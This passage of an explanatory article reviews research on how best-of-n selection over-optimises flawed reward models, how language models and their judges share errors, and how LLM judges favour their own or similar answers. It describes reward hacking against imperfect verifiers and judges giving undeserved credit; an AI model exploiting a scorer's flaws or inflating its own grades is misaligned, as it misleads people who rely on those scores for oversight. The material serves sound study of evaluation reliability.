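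Bounded scores can fail in a similar way. Suppose a judge measures quality perfectly, except that one answer in 1,000 contains something that earns full marks regardless of quality. The expected quality of the selected answer rises to about 2.3 with 100 to 200 attempts. By 1,000 attempts it has fallen to 1.2, because at least one such answer turns up 63% of the time, and by 5,000 it is close to zero. An audit of 200 ordinary answers would miss the judge's flaw 82% of the time.

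For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe a rise and fall that needs only normal distributions. Suppose right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. A small search mostly finds right answers. A large one depends on the extremes, where wrong answers eventually win. If the average scores differ by D and the standard deviations by E, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly:

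n = exp(D² / 2E²)

With D = 1, this is about 7 answers if E is 0.5 but about 3,000 if E is 0.25. A small change in the spread of scores can therefore determine whether selection fails after a few answers or only at a scale rarely used in practice. Yano and colleagues tested six reward models on mathematics and programming problems with 10,000 answers each. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. As n grew, accuracy fell in some settings and kept rising or levelled off in others.

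### Experiments on over-optimising a reward model

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect in a classic 2022 study. Using people would have required a huge number of human judgements, so they used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by a proxy's score, or trained a model to increase that score, and recorded how the gold model scored the results.

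The gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed the curve:

Gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows very slowly: 1.35 for n = 16, 2.43 for n = 1,000 and 3.16 for n = 60,000. The constants α and β describe how useful the proxy is at first and how quickly it fails. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If the peak came at 16 answers, the benefit would be gone at about 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

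Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks. Increasing the answering model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed the distance at which the peak occurred. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself to raise its score, also produced a rise and fall, but the curve had a different shape.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to extremal effects, because with regressional error alone the gold score would have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the answers the proxy overrates most also tend to be bad. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

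One riddle from the experiment asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, its top answer was about a tornado, which it scored almost four times as high as the sponge, but the gold model scored that answer below average. Out of 30,000, the proxy's top answer was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it higher than the sponge. The gold model can also be wrong. It was built on the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies, and the experiment could not detect any error they shared.

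In a follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much search a given amount of training data can support. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. The highest gold score rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further gain required far more data than the last. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted about equally well. In their theoretical model, the number of answers worth searching can grow at most in proportion to the number of comparisons.

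In several other experiments, the quality of the scorer determined whether more search helped. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) found that with 16 to 64 candidates, a weaker evaluator became more likely to pick a wrong answer, while a stronger one kept improving the results. On school mathematics problems, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that accuracy rose and then fell as ordinary best-of-n selection used more candidates. Penalising unfamiliar answers prevented the fall. In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that robots completed tasks safely more often as the number of candidate actions grew, provided the verifier was perfect. When errors were deliberately added to the verifier, a larger search could erase the gains and increase safety violations. A growing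 share of the unsafe actions it selected were ones the verifier had predicted to be safe.

### When the generator shares the judge's bias

In the example of the judge with a rare flaw, a small search was fairly safe because the model seldom wrote the answers that the judge overrated. When the model and the judge share a bias, the model writes such answers all the time. Keep the judge exactly as it was, but suppose that one answer in 10, instead of one in 1,000, earns undeserved full marks:

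| Answers compared | True quality, flaw in 1 of 1,000 | True quality, flaw in 1 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 1.74 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 2.27 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.19 | 0.00 |

With the shared flaw, quality peaks at 5 answers and has lost half its gain by 16. Even a developer who kept searches small as a precaution would already be past the peak.

The effect is starker on a question with one right answer. The model from the inequality example gives the right count, 19, in only 10% of attempts and otherwise answers 20. Given 16 attempts, an oracle would find a correct answer 81% of the time. A judge that also counts 20 will choose 20 whenever it is available. Even with only two attempts, this preference for the model's usual answer cuts accuracy from 10% to 1%, because the judge chooses 19 only when both attempts give it.

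Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, extend the argument to training. A reward supplied by a language model inherits that model's blind spots, and they suggest that a model and its evaluator can come to share blind spots when developers update both over time. This is a hypothesis from a survey, and direct evidence has to come from experiments in which a model trains on its own verdicts. Some of those experiments end in collapse.

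Shared bias also undermines attempts to detect the problem from scores alone. Yano and colleagues propose a rule that stops the search early without true labels. It divides the scores into a higher and a lower group, assumes the higher group contains the right answers, and estimates when the wrong ones will catch up. This assumption was rarely wrong for the reward models they tested. For a judge that counts 20, however, the higher group would be the wrong answers.

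True labels are more effective at exposing a shared bias than a rare flaw. A bias that affects one answer in 10 will appear about 20 times in an audit of 200, so anyone who checks those answers against an oracle can easily find it.

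## Comparisons of many models against an answer key

Public leaderboards provide good data on shared errors because they test many models on the same exam questions and keep each model's answers alongside the answer key. For any two models, a researcher can find the questions both got wrong and count how often they chose the same wrong option.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues compared many models' answers with an answer key, using data from two leaderboards. One, run by the AI company Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. The other, Stanford University's HELM, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options.

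When two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% of the time. On HELM, the figures were 60% and 33%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

Some pairs of models made nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both failed about 22% of the HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A developer who used one to judge the other to avoid self-evaluation would still have been doing something very close to it.

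A regression then estimated which features of a pair go with more matching. On Hugging Face, when both models were wrong, they matched about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and about 8 points more often if they shared a base architecture. More accurate models also matched more often. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies matched about 60% of the time, compared with about 74% for two that were each one standard deviation above average. On Hugging Face the figures were 40% and 45%, so accuracy had a smaller effect there than a shared architecture. A shared company added only 2 points on HELM, which suggests that picking a judge from another company would have removed little of the overlap.

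### Using one of the models as a judge

Kim and colleagues next took the most accurate model from each company on HELM, or from each architecture on Hugging Face, and used each model's answers as the answer key. As mentioned earlier, these judges scored weaker models too high and stronger ones too low. The inflation was especially large for models from the judge's own family.

The inflated scores of weaker models are the more informative half of the pattern, because a model can be weaker than the judge without gaining from its grading, like model B in the earlier example.

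Let c be the share of jointly failed questions on which the model and the judge give the same wrong answer. By the inflation formula, a matching judge inflates the model's score only if the model fails more than 1/(1 + c) of the questions the judge fails. At the HELM average of c = 0.60, this threshold is 62.5%. A model with 70% accuracy and errors independent of the judge's would fail only 30% of those questions. So models of moderate accuracy that gained from these judges must have tended to fail the same questions as the judge and to choose the same wrong answers.

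### Measuring similarity with CAPA

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that read the answers they grade, which a matching judge never does. They first needed a measure of how alike two models are. The share of questions on which the models agree is inadequate, because accurate models often agree simply by being right. For example, two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of questions.

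Their measure, *chance adjusted probabilistic agreement* or CAPA, takes out the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Observed agreement.** Each model gives every option a probability. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. Then average over all questions. The result is the chance that an answer drawn from one model matches an answer drawn from the other.
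2. **Expected agreement.** Let p₁ and p₂ be the average probability that each model gives to the correct option. Independent models would both be right with probability p₁p₂. They would both be wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), and on a question with k options their wrong answers would then match one time in k − 1. Expected agreement is p₁p₂ plus the chance of matching wrong answers.
3. **Adjustment.** CAPA is the excess agreement as a share of the largest possible excess:

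**CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)**

A CAPA of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and a value near 1 means they almost always agree.

Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions, each with options A and B. The first model gives A a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, and the second model gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The correct answer is A on the first question and B on the second. Observed agreement is 0.66 on the first question and 0.56 on the second, or 0.61 on average. Each model gives the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so expected agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. CAPA is (0.61 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.21.

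Tieman and Markou (2026) object in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* that CAPA also counts agreement on correct answers, so it is not a rate of shared errors. Suppose two models are right on the same half of a four-option exam and always choose different wrong answers on the other half. They never give the same wrong answer, yet their CAPA is 0.25. CAPA is still relevant, because a model does benefit when its judge fails on the same questions, but it mixes overlap in which questions the models fail with overlap in which wrong answers they choose.

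### Whether judges score similar models higher

Goel and colleagues used nine judges and 39 models, all with publicly available weights. The 8,707 questions came from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and all made sense without the options. Each model answered each question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. Goel and colleagues calculated the similarity and accuracy figures from the multiple-choice answers. The judges then marked each written answer right or wrong without seeing a reference answer.

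Models more similar to the judge received higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.84. Most of this correlation could arise without any bias by the judge, because the judges were mostly capable models, and capable models resemble one another and deserve higher scores. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations to test whether, among equally accurate models, those more similar to the judge still scored higher.

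All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, as measured by CAPA, after controlling for accuracy. The partial correlations ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and were generally higher for smaller judges. For Qwen2.5 72B, the regression implies that a model with a CAPA 0.1 higher would score about 4.7 points higher at the same accuracy. The estimates are rough because each came from only 38 or 39 models, many of them closely related. For Llama 3.3 70B, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.03 to 0.60.

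As a judge, Qwen2.5 72B seems to have ranked a weaker model above a stronger one. It passed 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative, Qwen2.5 7B, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5 7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time.

The judge graded written answers, but the accuracy figures come from multiple choice. Goel and colleagues checked the written answers separately by giving five strong models the options, with the correct one marked, and taking a majority vote. Most models ranked in roughly the same order in both formats, but the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models (versions trained to follow requests) did unusually well on written answers. The small Qwen model may therefore have deserved more than 41%, and the reversal may be smaller than it looks, or absent.

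The same mismatch could inflate the partial correlations for the Qwen and Gemma judges. It is a less natural explanation for the Llama 3.1 8B judge, which had the highest partial correlation. In the five-model check, judges also generally passed too many wrong answers, though most ranked strong and weak models sensibly. Qwen2.5 72B was good at rejecting weak models' errors but more lenient with those of strong models, which were also the models most similar to it.

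The later study *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) avoids the objection to CAPA by looking at failures directly. It found that dependence between a judge's failures and a model's was associated with the judge passing too many wrong answers. This measure also detected links that general similarity measures missed. Dependence estimated on MMLU-Pro remained informative on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

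### Tasks without answer options

Multiple-choice tests make shared errors easy to count, but they also make them more likely, because each question has only a few wrong answers. Open-ended tasks allow many more wrong answers. There is less evidence about shared errors on these tasks, and it is harder to interpret.

Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand. They then subtracted the human rating from each model's rating. For two typical models from different companies, the resulting differences had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates the models' shared error, because an odd human rating makes both models appear wrong in the same direction.

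They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every firm had ranked applicants at random. Some of them may have been poor candidates, so shared errors may have caused only part of the difference.

Language models also tend to make the same errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier work, so the comparison is only suggestive. Errors can also be correlated without bad reasoning, because all sensible forecasters miss in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

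*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used human ratings where no answer key could exist. Contreras gave 25 models from 17 developers a questionnaire about their own behaviour and collected 2,500 of their replies to ordinary requests. Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, rated the replies, each skipping those from its own company's models, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

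On one trait, responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. The correlation with the judges remained after controlling for length and formatting. A developer who checked the self-descriptions only against model judges would have thought them fairly accurate. One explanation is that the judges and the assessed models share an idea of what a helpful assistant is like that people don't entirely share.

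I would give this result little weight. Responsiveness was one of five traits, and the average correlations across all five were 0.13 with judges and 0.09 with humans. The difference on responsiveness had a p-value of 0.042, with no correction for testing several traits. The human ratings were also noisier, which lowers their correlation with anything. Judges and humans agreed reasonably well on responsiveness, at 0.59.

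### Whether stronger models err more alike

Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, which suggests that the problem will not fade as models improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Average CAPA rose with accuracy in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects. It was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

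This agrees with the regressions by Kim and colleagues, but the two studies drew on the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so they do not fully replicate each other. The link with accuracy was stronger on HELM, which is a separate source. All these models are now old.

More recent work suggests that the overlap persists. Hossain and colleagues asked judges to choose the better answer in each of 400 labelled pairs from the RewardBench test. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five smaller open models were right 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20. Across six leading models, including three from Google, errors were about as correlated between two models from different companies as between two from Google.

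Tieman and Markou tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question. They compared how often two models' wrong answers matched with how often the other 36 models' wrong answers to the same questions did. This baseline accounts for wrong options that many models choose. Pairs still shared more errors than the baseline would predict, with an average excess of about 0.14 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Some of this excess may come from question difficulty, because the baseline does not appear to account for questions that nearly every model fails.

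They also found a possible warning sign that needs no answer key. They measured how much two models' open-ended writing had in common by compressing the texts together, adjusting for character frequency. Pairs with the most in common had an excess of 0.167, compared with 0.086 for pairs with the least. This relationship is weak, but it had the same direction on all ten benchmarks. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference.

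Two smaller studies add some support. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 models shared wrong answers with two smaller Claude models more often than expected by chance, but the result did not clearly extend to the larger Claude Opus 4.7. That comparison used only 46 science questions, which is too few to conclude much about a trend.

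None of these studies identifies the cause. Models may learn the same misconceptions from overlapping training data, or later training may push them toward the same kind of answer. Goel and colleagues found a steeper trend among instruction-tuned models. In a handful of comparisons, the base version of Falcon3 7B had a CAPA of 0.02 to 0.04 with similar models from Meta and Mistral, while the instruction-tuned versions had 0.16 to 0.17. Changing the architecture seemed to matter less.

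By contrast, when Hossain and colleagues trained three small models further with reinforcement learning, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that more capable models behaved more alike when acting as financial traders, but it also did not establish the mechanism. A proper test would make a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

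### Wrong answer keys and tempting wrong answers

Some of these shared errors may be correct answers that a faulty answer key marks wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found ambiguous questions and incorrect keys in widely used tests, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that later benchmarks had inherited errors from MMLU-Pro's key. Ding reports a question for which the key lists B but every model answered D.

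Two models may make the same mistake because a wrong option is tempting, but the mistake is still real, and a judge that shares it will pass a wrong answer. If the key itself is wrong, however, a judge is right to pass a correct answer that the key marks wrong.

Models' answers may also match because the models favour the same letter when unsure, even if they share no belief. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) rotated the options for 24 models and found that letter preference produced the largest pattern in their errors apart from overall skill. That pattern depended on a single very small model, so letter preference probably explains little of the overlap among strong models.

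Wrong keys alone probably can't explain the averages Kim and colleagues found. Suppose two models always give the same answer when the key is wrong, and otherwise choose wrong options at random. To produce those averages, wrong keys would have to account for about 34% of the questions both models fail on Hugging Face and 40% on HELM. If two models fail the same 22% of HELM questions, about 9% of all questions on the exam would have to have wrong keys.

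The objection is much more serious for the strongest models, because they make few real errors. For example, two judges might make independent real errors on a set of answer pairs where 4% of the labels are wrong. If each judge appears to be right 66% of the time, the wrong labels produce an error correlation of only 0.02. If each appears to be right 92% of the time, the correlation is 0.43. A few wrong labels could therefore create most of the gap that Hossain and colleagues found between leading and smaller models on RewardBench.

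Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by flipping up to 10% of them at random, and the average correlation barely changed. But they report this check for their ten weaker judges, for which the calculation above also predicts little effect. Their second set of pairs, which concerned safety, is more reassuring. The three leading judges agreed with those labels only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. If the judges' errors were independent, about 24% of the labels would have to be wrong to produce that correlation. That is possible for a subject on which people disagree, but it is far more than occasional mistakes would explain.

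Experts could settle much of the question for RewardBench by re-examining the pairs on which the leading judges all contradict the label. Each judge contradicted the label on only about 32 of the 400 pairs, so the experts would have at most about 32 to check.

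## Controlled tests of whether judges favour their own answers

If judges give extra credit to models that resemble them, they should give the most to their own answers. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own answer over an equally good answer by another model. A judge that picks its own answer because that answer is better does not show self-preference.

Suppose a model answers 20 to the inequality problem and then, as a judge, chooses that answer over another model's 19. There are three possible explanations. The judge may not know enough to see that 20 is wrong, in which case it would choose 20 whichever model wrote it. It may find the answer convincing because the text is familiar, in which case it would also favour another model's answer in similar words. Or it may recognise the answer as its own and favour it for that reason, which is the only one of the three that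 is favouritism in the ordinary sense.

### Recognition and familiarity

The explanation that models favour their own answers because they recognise them comes from an experiment on news summaries. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of summaries, one by the model being tested and one by another model or a person. They asked each model which summary was better and, separately, which it had written. All three models tended to prefer their own summaries, and GPT-4 identified its own 73.5% of the time.

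They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, which raised accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing lengths or counting vowels, showed the same relationship. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, but a model trained to pick its own summary from a pair may keep doing so when asked which summary is better.

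In another test, Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary with its source. When they swapped the labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labelled as their own, but only on one of the two sets of articles. Llama 2 showed no clear change. GPT-4 also showed signs of self-preference when it rated summaries one at a time, although in that format it almost never identified a summary as its own.

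Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead proposed familiarity as the cause of the bias. They used conversations in which people had already chosen between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. In one case, a user asked for a list of "the blue items". GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

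Wataoka and colleagues measured familiarity using *perplexity*, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. They could calculate it for six of their eight judges. Four of the six favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did, and treated their own answers and other models' answers about the same when perplexity was equal. These results are what we would expect if judges favour their own answers because they are familiar. However, the researchers could not calculate perplexity for GPT-4, the judge with the largest self-preference.

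Neither study had an answer key, so a judge that preferred its own answer may sometimes have been right.

### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics problems from MATH-500, multiple-choice factual questions from MMLU, and programming exercises. Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers checked each answer against an answer key or program test, so they could separate pairs in which only the judge's answer was correct from pairs in which only the other model's was.

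Models that were better at solving the problems chose their own answers more often when judging, and those choices were usually correct. On MATH-500 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the largest Qwen and Llama judges were right more than 95% of the time when they preferred their own answer. But when Qwen2.5 72B's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, Qwen chose its own 86% of the time on MATH-500 and 73% on MMLU. On both tests, stronger judges were more likely to favour their own answers when those answers were wrong.

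These results are compatible because strong judges' own answers are seldom wrong. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another model's in 100 pairs, each with one correct answer, and its own is correct in 95. If it chooses its own answer in all 95 and in 4 of the other 5, then 96% of its choices of itself are correct (95 of 99). But it also chooses itself in 80% of the pairs where its own answer is wrong (4 of 5).

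True labels let us tell whether a judge's preference for its own answer is deserved, but not what causes an undeserved preference. A judge that chooses its own wrong answer has already failed the question, so it may not know which answer is right.

### A control with another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They start by splitting a judge's bias into two parts. For each pair, the judge's vote is the probability it gives to choosing its own answer. Let a be the share of pairs in which its answer is truly better, w its average vote for itself in those pairs, and v its average vote for itself in the pairs it should lose. Then:

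**Bias = (1 − a)v − a(1 − w)**

The first product is *unearned credit*, the votes a judge gives its own answers when they are worse. The second is *unrecognised merit*, the votes it withholds from its own answers when they are better. This is the general inflation formula with votes in place of pass-or-fail verdicts. Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 70% of pairs, and the judge gives it 90% of the vote in those pairs and 50% in the rest. The judge then has 15 points of unearned credit (30% × 50%) and 7 of unrecognised merit (70% × 10%), for a net bias of 8 points.

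Favouritism would show up in v, but so would guessing. The control separates them in four steps:

1. Take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than an opponent's.
2. Record the judge's vote for its own answer against the opponent's.
3. Replace the judge's answer with a third model's answer that was also worse than the opponent's, and record the vote for that.
4. Subtract the second vote from the first.

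The two votes should be about equal if the judge merely can't tell which answer is right, but the first should be higher if the judge favours its own answers.

On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave 35.5% of the vote to its own wrong answers and 35.2% to other models' wrong answers. Authorship made almost no difference, though the first figure alone could have been mistaken for self-preference. Qwen2.5 72B gave 62.0% to its own wrong answers and 42.7% to other models', so it still favoured its own by 19.3 points after the control.

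Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier experiments, covering 37,448 comparisons. They conclude that evaluator uncertainty, the judge's difficulty in telling which answer is better, accounts for 89.6% of the self-preference measured by the earlier methods. With the control, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

The control also removed the effect on the news summaries that had been used as evidence for the recognition explanation. GPT-4 gave slightly less than half the vote to its own worse summaries, and 18 to 23 points more to the worse summaries from other models that replaced them. Some of the replacements may have been better than GPT-4's summaries, because GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse and the replacements came from large, mostly newer models.

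The 89.6% figure matches the plain average of the percentage reductions in measured self-preference across 50 combinations of judge and dataset, excluding the news summaries. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge gave other models' wrong answers more credit than its own. Capping those at 100% lowers the average only to about 85%. But the reductions vary widely between judges. For Qwen2.5 72B, between 31% and 40% of the measured self-preference remained on each of the three tasks with true labels. For Gemma 2 9B on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, more than half remained.

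To help interpret the remainder, the researchers ran two further checks. In the first, they used only replacements that reached the same wrong answer as the judge, so mainly the working and wording differed. On average across mathematics, factual questions and code, eight of the 11 judges gave their own version no extra credit. Llama 3.3 70B and the two largest Qwen judges still gave theirs 8 to 13 points more, so sharing the wrong answer doesn't fully explain their preference.

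The second check used only replacements from the two models closest to the judge in ability. The extra credit fell from 11.6 to 3.9 points for Qwen2.5 32B and from 12.8 to 7.9 for Qwen2.5 72B. Some of the remainder may therefore be deserved, because a strong model's wrong answer can contain mostly sound reasoning, while a weaker model's wrong answer to the same question may contain little or none.

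### Whether larger models favour themselves more

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that larger models showed less self-preference, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found on mathematics and factual questions. Roytburg and colleagues reused the earlier study's data, and their results show how the conflict can arise. The table gives the votes of six Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval requests where Llama 3.1 70B gave the better answer:

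| Judge | Vote for its own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | +3.3 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

The smallest judges are close to guessing, so they give half the vote to any worse answer, including their own. Larger judges are better at rejecting worse answers, and the first column falls. But they improve faster on other models' answers than on their own, so the difference grows. Self-preference therefore falls with size by one measure and rises by the other. (A majority of three other language models decided which answer was better, so these are not true labels in the strict sense.)

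The way a study counts votes also affects how strongly a judge appears to favour its own answers. Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong answer 86% of the time on MATH-500 by Chen and colleagues' count, but gave it only 54.1% of the vote in the later study. Both studies showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders. Chen and colleagues counted a win in one order and a tie in the other as a full win, while the later study averaged the probabilities across the two orders. This difference probably explains part of the gap.

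The two studies also disagree about whether it helps to have judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. Chen and colleagues found that judges then favoured their own wrong answers less. In the other study, which used the control, the benefit was inconsistent. On MMLU, reasoning cut the extra credit that Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers from 23.3 points to 9.7. On MATH-500, it raised the extra credit from Qwen2.5 14B from −2.8 points to 18.4.

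### Why the score stays inflated

The control weakens the claim that judges favour their own work, because it shows that they give nearly as much credit to other models' wrong answers. But that credit still counts towards every model's score. In the worked example, the judge had a net bias of 8 points. If 89.6% of its votes for its own worse answers came from uncertainty and the rest from favouritism, removing the favouritism would only reduce the bias to 6.4 points.

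The remaining error also affects some models more than others. Suppose the judge ignores who wrote each answer when it grades models A and B. It passes half of all wrong answers on questions it would get wrong, and a tenth on questions it would get right. Model A is wrong on 40% of the exam, with 16% where the judge would also be wrong and 24% where it would be right, so A gets 8 + 2.4 = 10.4 points of undeserved credit. Model B is wrong on 30%, with 6% where the judge would also be wrong and 24% where it would be right, so B gets 3 + 2.4 = 5.4 points.

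The judge's own answers gain 10 points, even though only 20% of them are wrong, because all its errors fall on questions it cannot judge. An observer could easily mistake this for a preference for its own answers. The size of the error matters more than its cause to someone who wants an accurate score, but the cause determines the remedy. Hiding which model wrote each answer would not help here, but using a judge that fails on different questions would.

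### Separating familiarity from recognition

Comparing a judge's support for its own family of models with its support for other families can make differences in answer quality look like bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, with each family judging all the others. By this standard comparison, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi neutral, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

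Awuni and colleagues compared how often different judges chose the same family's answers. Each family's judge chose that family's answers more often than the other judges did, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. Even the Yi judge, which chose Yi's answers 49.7% of the time, showed a preference, because the other judges chose them only 42.1% of the time. No judge graded its own answers, so this is family preference, which is closely related to self-preference. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for human quality ratings.

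Familiarity statistically accounted for much of the family effect. On average, the judge assigned each token (a word or part of a word) in a same-family answer about twice the probability it assigned to one in another family's answer. Controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61%. But predictability and lack of knowledge are hard to separate, because a judge that would make a certain mistake itself will also assign high probability to text containing that mistake.

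*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed wording as a cue that models could use to recognise their own answers. Ten models were given the same list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients and asked to choose the best 20 for a story. The models then rated one another's selections from 1 to 7. Because the sentences came from a shared list, the selections could not reveal a model's writing style. A simple classifier could still identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

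Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The advantage was essentially zero after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. The researchers then labelled selections that each judge had previously scored about equally. Calling a selection "your own" instead of another model's raised its score by about 0.4 points, whether or not the label was true, and all ten judges showed the effect.

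This experiment supports only half of the recognition explanation. A judge's belief about who wrote an answer can change its verdict, but the judges didn't seem to form that belief on their own. They may do so with ordinary prose, which gives a judge more clues.

A medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answer. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced this bias by about 8%, although one would expect it to increase the bias. This suggests that labels are not the main cause, and hiding them would have been a poor safeguard. However, the outside judges' rankings are not ground truth, and a judge may rank its own answer higher than they do because the misconception behind the answer also affects its judgement.

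### Grading with yes-or-no criteria

Developers increasingly replace general judgements with a *rubric*, a list of specific criteria that the judge marks as met or unmet. This might leave less room for self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 judges on criteria that a program can check. Some came from IFEval, a set of instructions such as "no commas", and others were tests of computer programs from LiveCodeBench.

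The study measured how often each judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. It then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

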